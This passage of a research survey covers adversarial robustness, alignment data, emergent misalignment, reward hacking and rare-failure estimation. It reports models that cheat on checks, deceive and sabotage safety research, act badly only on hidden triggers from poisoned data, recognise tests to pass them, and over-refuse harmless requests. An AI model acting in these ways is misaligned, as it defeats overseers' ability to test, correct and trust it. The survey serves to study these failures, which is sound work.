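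Salvatore and colleagues did not reduce the dimension on its own to test whether doing so makes a network robust. One of their networks withstood attacks on 43% of test images even though its participation ratios ranged from 1,397 to 3,016, so moderate robustness evidently does not require low-dimensional sets.

The measurements also didn't include a count of labelled examples. Designers could add an eleventh class, "none of these", and generate noise images for it with almost no effort. The dimension estimates don't show how many of these images it would take to shrink the sets of inputs assigned to the other ten classes.

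### Errors close to ordinary photographs

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) began their search at photographs instead of noise. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they looked for the shortest change that altered the network's answer, then for the shortest one perpendicular to the first, and so on for 50 directions. For an ordinary network, the changes became visible to people only after about the fiftieth direction. For an adversarially trained network, which learns from images altered to fool it, they became visible at about the twentieth.

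The distance to an error grew slowly from one direction to the next. It also stayed short for most random mixtures of these directions, so the errors aren't confined to a few isolated lines. Adversarial training moved the errors farther away and mattered much more than the choice of architecture or the accuracy on unaltered images. Paiton and colleagues stopped at fifty directions, a small share of 3,072, because of the computation required.

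In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested whether the input dimension itself matters by using the same photographs at four resolutions, from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. They trained 192 networks, each at one resolution, and measured the change needed to fool a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. For an adversarially trained network that classified photographs of vegetable seeds, the typical change per colour value fell from about 4.0 brightness levels out of 255 at the lowest resolution to 1.7 at the highest. The total length of the change grew from 1.7 to 4.6, but it was spread over 39 times as many colour values.

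The proofs that errors lie close to almost every input in high dimensions predict this pattern, but they assume that the inputs of each class are spread widely. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues enclosed the images of each class in a box and estimated its volume as e^(−λn), where n is the number of values per image. For the seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96, so the classes fill a rapidly shrinking share of the space. The proofs then give no useful bound, and a robust classifier may exist. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the errors come from the geometry of the data or from the networks' architecture.

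### Intrinsic dimension and the speed of improvement

The low intrinsic dimension of natural images may help explain how quickly average performance improves as networks grow. When data is plentiful, a network's average loss tends to fall as N^(−α), where N is its number of parameters. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, proposed that the intrinsic dimension of the data determines α.

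Their argument is another count of cells. Suppose a network divides a d-dimensional surface into about N cells, each with a side of about N^(−1/d), and fits a linear function in each. For a smooth target, the error within a cell is proportional to the square of its side, so the squared error is proportional to the fourth power. This gives

α ≈ 4/d.

If d is 20, α is 0.2, and halving the loss takes 32 times as many parameters.

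Sharma and Kaplan tested this on small networks that learned to imitate random "teacher" networks with between 2 and 19 inputs. As the number of inputs rose, 4/α rose in proportion and stayed close to the intrinsic dimension, which they measured from the signals in each network's last hidden layer. The relationship also held fairly well for simple image classifiers, but not for language models, whose α of 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53, while the measured dimension was at least 90. This doesn't contradict the theory, which allows α to exceed 4/d when the target has additional structure, but it makes the measured dimension a poor guide to how fast a language model will improve.

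The same count suggests that the loss should fall about as m^(−4/d) with m error-free examples, since each cell needs at least one example. However, Sharma and Kaplan varied the number of parameters in their main tests, and both versions of the prediction concern the average loss on natural inputs, not altered ones.

### How robust accuracy grows with data and computing power

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how robust accuracy depends on the number of training images. CIFAR-10 has too few for this, so they used image generators to make more. They adversarially trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images and fitted the formula

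loss = A/N^α + B/m^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters and m the number of images. E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. B and E depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones.

The fit showed that earlier researchers had used networks that were too large for their training sets. By better balancing network size and training data, Bartoldson and colleagues raised the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 71% to 73.71%. Their network learned from 300 million different synthetic images, 6,000 times as many as in the original training set. The √d bound of Schmidt and colleagues suggests a factor of only about 55 for inputs of this size, but it comes from a much simpler model of the data.

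The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect synthetic images and unlimited computing power. People score about 90% on the attacked images, and matching them would take roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available in 2024. The record network used a little over 10^21 operations. The estimate extends the fitted curve by nearly nine orders of magnitude, so the true number could be very different, and a more efficient training method would change the curve.

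The attack may explain the ceiling. Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the best network. The team judged 727 of these images invalid because too few of the four recognised the original class. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. An attack could, for example, make a horse look like another animal to people as well as to the network. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's score to 79.49% and the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%. The estimate assumes that people would correctly classify every image that the network did.

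In the terms used for the proofs, the benchmark requires the label to be constant in the ball. For about 7% of the test images, the attack found a point in the ball where that label no longer seemed right. The study was small and its participants were members of the research team, but it suggests that part of the gap between 74% and 100% comes from a flaw in the benchmark. The gap between 79% and 96% on valid images is still large.

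Progress on the benchmark since then has been modest. In July 2026, the most robust CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench had a robust accuracy of 75.28%, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). The ranking's newest CIFAR-10 entries date from 2024, so it may not reflect what current methods can do. The leading network labels 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary network. Across the ranking's CIFAR-10 networks for this attack, adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy by an average of 7.6 percentage points compared with ordinary training of the same or a similar architecture. The 30 ImageNet networks have a mean robust accuracy of 47%, even though the attack can change each colour value by at most 4 levels.

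Larger networks also fail less often when images change in ways not designed to fool them. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) finds that the average failure rate falls by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. This average covers random perturbations, masks that hide part of the image and natural shifts in the kind of picture, so it gives little information about the worst image within a small distance.

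### The Yudkowsky–Christiano exchange

Yudkowsky and Christiano had their 2018 disagreement in the comments on *Paul’s research agenda FAQ*, a summary of Christiano's plan for aligning advanced AI. The plan relied on training to produce systems that accept human correction. Yudkowsky called the odd errors he expected "squiggles" and cited adversarial examples as evidence that current networks have them. He didn't expect anyone to have a competitive training method that avoided squiggles by the time people tried to build general AI with machine learning.

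Christiano expected adversarial training to work with large enough networks and enough data. He also doubted that alignment required the learned function to match the intended labels exactly. It might be enough for a system never to make irrecoverable failures, and designers could leave a wide margin around them.

Bartoldson and colleagues found that robust accuracy rose smoothly with capacity and data, which supports Christiano's view that both help. But Yudkowsky had said that no realistic amount of computing power would remove the squiggles, and 10^30 operations for ten classes of tiny photographs fits his prediction better. Christiano didn't say how much would be enough. The benchmark also doesn't test his weaker aim, because it treats every wrong label as equally bad.

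The dispute also concerns whether the errors are arbitrary flaws. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who trained a network only on adversarial examples. For instance, they could alter a photograph of a bird slightly so that another network classified it as a bicycle, then label it "bicycle". The new network did well on unaltered photographs, so the alterations must contain patterns that people don't notice but that help to predict the class of real photographs. If so, collecting more ordinary photographs would tend to reinforce a network's reliance on these patterns. Adversarial training can reduce that reliance because it includes images in which the patterns point to the wrong class.

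Bartoldson and colleagues note that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers and computed image changes of length up to 30 that altered the networks' answers. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. The altered images, shown for up to 0.8 seconds, also changed people's answers, but random changes of length 30 did not.

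*Ironing Out the Squiggles* takes this as a sign that better training, perhaps with more computing power, may eventually remove the squiggles. The evidence comes from images near real ones, so this is reasonable for small changes to photographs. But Salvatore and colleagues found that even the most robust networks confidently classify many images that look like noise to people.

More labels are also of limited help because people can be fooled. A commenter on the essay points out that adversarial training needs correct labels and a description of the changes an attacker may make. For photographs, researchers allow small changes and assume that the label stays the same. For an AI system that searches for real-world plans, nobody has a comparable list of permitted changes, and adversarial examples may also fool the people who judge the plans.

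## Evidence from fine-tuned and deployed language models

The alignment researcher Jacob Hilton's 2022 post, *How much alignment data will we need in the long run?*, explains how the number of examples of good behaviour needed to align an AI system affects how developers should work. If a small set is enough, they can examine every example closely and perhaps even consult the public. If they need a very large set, they have to delegate the labelling, write instructions, check the results and guard against people who insert bad examples on purpose. One reader pointed out that Google already delegates labelling for its search engine to thousands of professional raters, who follow a 200-page handbook on what makes a good result.

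Hilton gives several reasons to expect few labelled examples to be enough. Larger pretrained models learn a new task from fewer examples. Developers may need carefully prepared data only for the last few rounds of training, and models could do most of the judging of outputs. A model that already understands what its developers intend also needs very little further information to start acting on it.

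He also sees reasons for the opposite view. In reinforcement learning, a model receives only a score for each attempt, and learning a simple video game from scratch this way takes tens or hundreds of millions of samples. Even an infinitely large model would need some minimum amount of data. As models take on harder and more specialised tasks, developers will have to specify more about how to do them. And teaching a model in detail how people evaluate it could help it exploit the evaluation.

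At the time, developers were using thousands of hours of human feedback. One reader hoped a few hundred would be enough. Hilton also suspected that little data would be needed in the end, but thought developers would probably accept spending over 1% of total training costs on alignment, which would pay for more than a hundred times as much data as they were using. Another reader objected that data doesn't determine how a model generalises, since many policies fit any dataset equally well and some are bad.

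### Choosing among behaviours the model already has

Developers first pretrain a language model by training it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a much smaller set of prompts and answers. The pretraining text contains honest answers, lies, insults and polite refusals, so the pretrained model can already produce all of these. Fine-tuning may only have to make some of them more likely.

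The formula for finite classes of functions shows why fine-tuning can need few examples. Suppose pretraining leaves a million candidate behaviours, and fine-tuning picks one that fits all the examples. Then ln|H| is about 13.8, and roughly 1,800 examples are enough for 1% error with 99% confidence, however long the prompts are. The guarantee covers only the average error on prompts like those in the training set, so if two behaviours agree on all such prompts, fine-tuning may still pick the wrong one.

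Armen Aghajanyan, Luke Zettlemoyer and Sonal Gupta measured how small a change fine-tuning has to make in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020). They didn't adjust each parameter separately. They set

θ = θ₀ + Pz,

where θ₀ is the list of pretrained parameters, z is a short list of adjustable numbers, and P is a fixed random matrix that spreads each of those numbers over all the parameters. With only 200 numbers in z, the language model RoBERTa reached 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning on a task that asks whether two sentences mean the same thing. Larger pretrained models tended to need fewer numbers. The dimension in the paper's title is the length of z, which is unrelated to the intrinsic dimension of the inputs.

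The large version of RoBERTa has about 355 million parameters. At 32 bits per parameter, the formula for finite classes gives 79 billion examples for 10% error if training can adjust every parameter, and about 44,000 if it can adjust only 200. The lower figure is still a loose estimate, since the task has fewer than 4,000 training examples.

In *LIMA* (2023), the best-known demonstration of small-data instruction tuning, Chunting Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers. People rated its answers as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style of answer to give. The models are now old, but later safety work started from the same idea. *Think Before Refusal* (2025), for example,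 used 2,000 training examples, only 200 of which were harmful requests.

### Refusals from ten examples

Training a model to refuse harmful requests takes even fewer examples. Safety datasets for reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, had already shrunk from about 40,000 examples to about 1,000. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) fine-tuned three of these models and found that ten safety examples made each one much safer, in some cases as safe as 1,000 examples did.

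The paper calls this surface-level safety. After training on fixed refusal templates, the models repeated stock phrases and refused harmless requests. The examples had made refusal more likely without clearly showing when the models should not refuse.

Choosing better examples reduces false refusals more than adding more examples. Words such as "inject", "drop" and "execute" are alarming in some requests but routine in database programming. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) extracted such phrases from the harmful requests in a training set and built 248 harmless examples around them. These led to far fewer false refusals than about 22,000 harmless examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions, and still made the models safer against harmful prompts. The small set worked better because it contained cases where the rules "refuse harmful requests" and "refuse requests with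 alarming words" give different answers.

The wording of the desired answer also matters. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared models trained on statements of refusal, on the reasons for refusing, or on both. Training only on the reasons led to fewer refusals of harmless requests, and this remained true as the safety set grew from 256 to 2,048 examples.

### Written principles

Two models fine-tuned on the same examples can learn different values. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Model Spec Midtraining* by adding a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, in which a model trains on synthetic documents that discuss its Model Spec, a written description of how it should behave. The values the model learned from the later fine-tuning depended on which Model Spec the documents had discussed. The labelled examples did not determine the values on their own, and the documents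 supplied the missing inductive bias without adding any labelled examples.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) compares two training sets meant to stop a model from misbehaving when it acts as an agent in an ethical dilemma, such as one where it could blackmail someone. The first contained 84 million tokens of artificial dilemmas similar to those in the test. The second contained 3 million tokens of advice to users facing ethical dilemmas of their own. Both produced the same improvement, although the first set was 28 times as large.

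Anthropic also found that training on dilemmas similar to the test lowered the measured rate of misbehaviour without improving the results of separate automated audits. The company calls such training risky because it makes the test less able to detect any remaining problem. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants its models to follow, together with fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably, did improve behaviour in situations unlike the training data. Anthropic was using automated assessments of its own models, and the training sets differed in more than their subject. Still, the advice examples should have done worse if only coverage of the test situations mattered.

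### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't warn of it. The model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

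Control experiments show that this effect depends on context. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that training on secure code did not produce it, and neither did training on insecure code requested for educational purposes. The educational version used the same flawed answers and changed only the users' stated purpose.

OpenAI researchers reproduced the result and extended it to other subjects. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Each question had a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Fine-tuning on incorrect answers in any of the fields made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, and subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. A version of the model that had never had safety training also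 became misaligned, so fine-tuning can't cause this only by undoing safety training. Reinforcement learning had the same effect, even though the model received only a score for each answer.

Harmless-looking data can also make a model broadly misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues describe a training set with 90 answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as his favourite composer, among 3,000 ordinary examples. When a question used the same format as the 90, the trained model identified itself as Hitler and became broadly misaligned. According to Qureshi, who interviewed the researcher Owain Evans about this work for the 80,000 Hours Podcast in 2026, the data would have passed even a very thorough safety audit.

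A small training set can therefore change a model's answers on subjects the set doesn't cover, but this doesn't give designers control over those answers. The insecure-code examples specified only how to write code, and experts surveyed before publication failed to predict how the model's other answers would change.

### Why narrow training has broad effects

Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation in the model's internal signals. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each signal down into a few active features out of 2.1 million, each with its own direction in the space of signals. They selected the 1,000 features that had become more active after fine-tuning, then strengthened each one in the original model to test its effect. Ten features had an especially strong influence on misalignment. The strongest, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona", responds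 to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o's signals made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from a misaligned model's signals reduced the misalignment.

One possible explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character. Fine-tuning on bad answers then makes the model more likely to imitate a character who would give such answers, and that character also behaves badly on other subjects. On this account, fine-tuning both needs few examples and has side effects because it selects a whole pattern of behaviour already learned in pretraining.

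The change to the model can be very small. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the effect with an update of the form

W + uvᵀ

to a single weight matrix W, where u and v are lists of numbers. If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, the update has 10,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 25 million for the whole matrix.

A model can also learn to give bad answers in one field only. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, achieved this by adding a training penalty that discourages other changes in the model's behaviour. Without the penalty, the model learned to behave badly in other fields too. This broad solution fits the training data better and is less sensitive to small disturbances. They also found that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets developed nearly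 the same internal direction for misalignment. The preference for the broad solution is an inductive bias, like the preference for simple functions in small networks, but in this case it favoured an unwanted result.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that the direction is general. In one model, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. For medical advice and insecure code, it was −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.3%. A developer who relied on one general direction to repair models could therefore make some of them worse.

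Li and colleagues find that the spread follows distance from the training data, measured inside the model before fine-tuning. If x is the model's internal signal for a new prompt and μ is the average signal for the training prompts, the distance is

1 − (x · μ) / (|x| |μ|).

Researchers scored answers to 822 prompts for harmfulness. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and the harmfulness of the answers was −0.73, so closer prompts tended to draw more harmful answers. This figure comes from averaging groups of up to 20 prompts and choosing the internal layer that gave the best result, so distance is a weaker predictor for any single prompt. Developers also can't use it to predict what kind of behaviour will spread.

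Small changes to a prompt could still greatly change how harmful a model's answer was. Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of eight questions in 200 different ways, which barely changed each question's meaning. In the four models they report, the average harmfulness score for the same question varied by 51 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the added tokens. Distance barely predicted this variation, but a direction they fitted to the models' earlier scores had correlations of 0.53 to 0.75 with it. All four models had undergone harmful fine-tuning, so the figures don't describe ordinary models. But they show that a model's typical answer to a question can be a poor guide to its answers to nearly identical questions.

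### Reversing the change, and what remains

Fine-tuning can undo emergent misalignment about as easily as it causes it. Wang and colleagues further trained the model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code, this time using secure code. After 35 steps with four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers to their test questions were misaligned. The paper gives the number of examples needed as 120 in one place and 200 in another. Training on correct health advice instead worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned, although that model still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code.

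Dubiński and colleagues tested this kind of repair in more settings. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. After this, the model almost never gave misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the questions were formatted to resemble the code data, 0.41% of the answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate on the standard questions. Each rate is based on 2,400 answers (100 to each of eight questions from each of three models), so the difference is only about ten misaligned answers against one. The team got similar results with other conversation data and with another model, DeepSeek-V3.1.

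The gap was much larger when a single training set mixed good and bad examples. Even with 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. When the questions were formatted like the code data, the rate was 22% with only 20% insecure code. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

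With the fish recipes, a rule such as "behave badly when fish come up" fits every training example, and the standard questions can't detect it because they never mention fish. Good examples about other subjects don't contradict the rule, however many there are. Even the educational version of the insecure code had a hidden effect. In a context that resembled the training data, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, but GPT-4o only 0.3%.

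Anthropic saw a similar result in a more realistic setting when it trained a model in real programming environments after giving it hints about how to cheat on the tasks. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the model learned to cheat and also began to deceive people and sabotage safety research, which it hadn't been trained to do. Later training with human feedback made it behave well in conversation, but it remained misaligned when programming. Telling the model during training that cheating was allowed greatly reduced the spread from cheating to other bad behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues found that instructions of this kind can also leave a model with bad behaviour that appears only in particular contexts.

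### Uneven results in deployed models

Safety training can also affect some parts of an answer less than others. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that safety training changes a model's word probabilities mostly at the start of an answer. Most refusals open with a stock phrase, so training can fit the examples well by making that phrase more likely, and the rest of the refusal follows from it. The model therefore gets little training in recognising harm later in an answer. Qi and colleagues made models more robust by using training examples that also covered later parts of the answer.

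Safety training carries over less well to some languages. Yue Deng and colleagues found in 2023 that ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave harmful answers about three times as often in languages with little training text as in widely used ones. Translating a request doesn't change whether a model should refuse it, so a model that had learned the intended rule would behave the same way in every language. The models tested in 2023 are long out of date, but researchers are still working on the problem. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), for example, is about using templates to extend safety training to more languages.

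AI agents also differ greatly in how often they cheat by exploiting a loophole to pass a check without doing the task. In 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published results from 25 scenarios in its Frontier Hazard Tracker. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* gives a rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the lowest of any model, and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. At the high end, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* lists Grok 4.7 at 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%.

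Gray Swan says the cheating rate should be very close to zero, because agents have many opportunities to cheat in a day's work. If an agent has 20 independent opportunities in a day, a rate of 0.8% gives it a 15% chance of cheating at least once that day, and a rate of 4.1% gives it a 57% chance.

These rates depend heavily on the test. On CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, at 11%. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives 39% for the next best model and 78% for Grok. Gray Swan's 4.1% therefore cannot be used to predict how often the same model would cheat on different tasks.

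Neither test shows how much alignment data a developer would need to reach a given rate. Gray Swan traces the habit to training that rewards a model for passing a check, whether or not it did the work. More training with the same check would strengthen the habit. Models also differ in how far the habit spreads. In *Investigating reward hacking*, the research group EleutherAI trained two families of models to exploit some kinds of flaws in coding tasks and tested them on others. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models carried the habit over to new flaws much more readily than Alibaba's Qwen 3 models, which did so only when explicitly asked to cheat.

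### Broadening the training set

If models fail in situations unlike their training data, developers could make that data more varied, as Seth Herd proposed in *Broadening the training set for alignment* (January 2026). Herd, who once worked on object-recognition networks, uses forks to show that a new input can differ from the training data in several ways. If a network was trained on forks with three and five tines, a four-tined fork falls between its examples. A six-tined fork is unfamiliar only in its number of tines. A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a glass table, is unfamiliar in almost every respect. Herd suggests that a sudden chance to run the world would be just as unfamiliar to a chatbot.

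He would have developers broaden the data along both relevant and irrelevant dimensions. They would add the high-stakes decisions they worry about, such as whether to help a user who argues persuasively that the model should escape its developer's control. They would also vary irrelevant features (the setting, details and length of each scenario) so that the model learns to ignore them. A similar approach worked in robotics, where a drone trained only in simulated rooms with widely varying colours, textures and furniture could fly through real ones.

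One reader objected that nobody knows what these dimensions are. With numerical inputs, it is clear which ones lie outside the training range, but prompts are sequences of tokens and have no natural order. The reader also suspected that broadening the data even slightly would spread the examples far too thinly. The earlier cell counts suggest this would happen if all dimensions mattered equally.

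Herd agreed that nobody knows, but thought the dimensions that matter are probably abstract ones, such as honesty, which models seem to represent internally. If a model has one general feature for honesty, examples from a few settings may be enough to strengthen it everywhere. But the model may also have learned separate features for honesty when someone can tell and honesty when it matters, and training could strengthen only one of them.

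Experiments confirm that a dimension can affect a model's behaviour even if it seems irrelevant to people. Li and colleagues rewrote harmful advice as code, and insecure code as advice, without changing the content. The rewritten examples caused 52.5% less misalignment on average. Developers can sometimes find such a dimension by changing one feature of the data at a time, but only if they think to test that feature.

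Other readers pointed out that Anthropic seemed to have tried something like Herd's proposal with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model had become better at recognising tests. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would pass every evaluation it recognised. Herd conceded that the attempt seemed to have backfired and called this bad news. He suspected that the examples were too few and too similar in form, so the model could easily tell them apart from ordinary use.

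Anthropic's results from May 2026 fit that explanation. Training on prompts very similar to the test greatly reduced blackmail in the test but didn't improve results on the broader assessment, while training on principles and stories helped with both. This supports varying the form of the data more than adding many more high-stakes scenarios. Herd's harder question remains open, since nobody has found a way to predict which kinds of variety will make training carry over to situations that developers can't test.

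Herd raises a problem that variety won't solve. Suppose developers train a system to seek power ruthlessly and to reason well, then use a final round of training to make it conclude that it is a helpful assistant who would never seek power. Because the system reasons well, it might notice the contradiction and decide that the final round was wrong about its goals. Herd thinks ordinary development could create a milder version of this conflict, because companies also train models to increase user engagement and to solve hard problems.

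### Reasons other than too little data

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues that overfitting to the training examples isn't the main obstacle to generalising alignment. According to the post, the preference for simple functions helps competence spread to new situations but does much less for good values. Almost every environment rewards competence in some way, whereas only supervision aimed at human values rewards having them.

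Flawed training data might teach a model that answers to problems with logarithms usually begin with the digit 2. If the model later relies on such an answer to design a bridge, the result will conflict with other calculations, so the model can find and correct the mistake. If the training data instead sometimes rewarded flattery, the model might learn a mixture of kindness and a goal of making people dependent on it. No calculation would expose that goal as a mistake, and a model that detected it would judge it by the values it already had.

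The experiments support part of this argument. Cheating spreads when the reward is wrong, and more examples with the same flaw wouldn't correct it. But Wang and colleagues changed most of a misaligned model's measured behaviour with fewer than 200 correct examples, so current models' behaviour isn't hard to change when the examples are right. None of these experiments tests whether a more capable system would keep its flawed values if it examined them.

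If correcting a model takes only a few hundred examples, developers can check each one as closely as Hilton had in mind. They would catch an answer with a security flaw this way, but they would have missed the 90 answers about Hitler, because nothing was wrong with any of them individually.

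## Estimating rare failures by testing and by reading the weights

Developers can hold back some of their labelled examples to test the trained model. A long run of correct answers is evidence that failures are rare, and a short calculation gives an estimate of how rare.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on a share p of the inputs from some distribution. It passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−pn). If p is larger than 3/n, that probability is below e^(−3), or about 5%. After n tests without a failure, developers can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that

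p ≤ 3/n.

By the rule of three, a perfect score on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 would bound the error rate at 0.03%, and a bound of one in a billion would take three billion tests without a failure. To show that a deployment will produce fewer than one failure on average, developers need three times as many tests as the deployment has inputs. For an assistant that handles 100 million requests a day, 300 million tests without a failure would cover one day.

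The rule is the earlier formula for finite classes of functions, applied to a class of one, so it assumes that nobody used the tests to choose the model. If developers try 1,000 versions and keep one that passes every test, the bound rises to about 9.9/n.

The bound also holds only for the distribution that supplied the tests. Gilmer and colleagues' ReLU network passed 20 million random tests on the two spheres, which bounds its error rate on random points at 1.5 in ten million, but searching still found errors. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Tests on today's documents will never produce a failure, and changing the dates may not help, because a capable model could notice that other details don't fit.

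### Forecasting from near misses

A pass-or-fail test discards information, because language models usually sample their answers at random. A query that produced a refusal may still have had a small chance of producing a harmful answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the query's elicitation probability. For a specific answer, they can calculate it from the probabilities the model gives to that answer's tokens, which lets them measure values far below one in a million without sampling millions of answers.

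They then use extreme-value statistics, the theory of the largest values in a sample, to forecast the riskiest query in a much larger set. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p. For many distributions, the share of queries that score above ψ follows a simple law when ψ is large:

ln(share above ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in their test set and extend the line. Their forecast for the riskiest of n queries is the score at which the share equals 1/n.

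Suppose the riskiest query in a hundred has an elicitation probability of 10^-9, and the riskiest in a thousand has 10^-6. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and under this law it shrinks by a third again each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The forecast is therefore 10^-4 for the riskiest query in 10,000 and about 0.2% for the riskiest in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by much more. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude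 and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers drew at least 100 answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for telltale keywords. The method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the riskiest query would produce an answer containing one more than half the time.

Jones and colleagues also found that the total risk could be high even when no single query was likely to produce a harmful answer. If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of doing so, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

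The forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, so they don't cover attackers who adapt to the model. The experiments extrapolate by about three orders of magnitude, but deployed models can receive billions of queries a day. The method also needs near misses, which a rule like the 30-bit lock never produces.

### Probabilities too small to sample

Anyone who can read the lock's rule can work out how often a random code opens it. All 30 bits must match, and each matches half the time, so the probability is 2^-30, or about one in a billion. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit where Hilton works, wants algorithms that can do this kind of calculation from a neural network's weights.

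Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call the general problem low probability estimation. Let M be a model, D a distribution of inputs, and C a test that returns 1 when an output shows the unwanted behaviour. The task is to estimate

Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D,

when this probability is too small for random sampling to find a single case.

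They experimented on transformers with one, two and four layers, using eight distributions of random text. The "unwanted behaviour" was ranking a particular token as the most likely to come next. They chose tokens that the models ranked first with a probability between 10^-9 and 10^-5, measured by running each model on 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method could use the equivalent of only 65,536 runs.

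The most accurate methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from an altered distribution q that makes the event more common. To correct for the change, it weights each input x by p(x)/q(x), its probability under the original distribution p divided by its probability under q. If a tenth of the sampled inputs trigger the event, and those inputs have an average weight of 10^-7, the estimated probability of the event is 10^-8.

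The next best method uses the signals in the network's last hidden layer. It splits each signal into two uncorrelated parts, treats the parts as independent, and pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 runs into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Both methods beat plain sampling.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) points out that this comparison adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't know. It also reports that importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest tokens because it never finds an input that triggers them. The paper's own method splits a rare event into successive steps. For example, an event with probability 10^-8 becomes eight steps, each with probability one in ten. The method searches among internal signals instead of texts.

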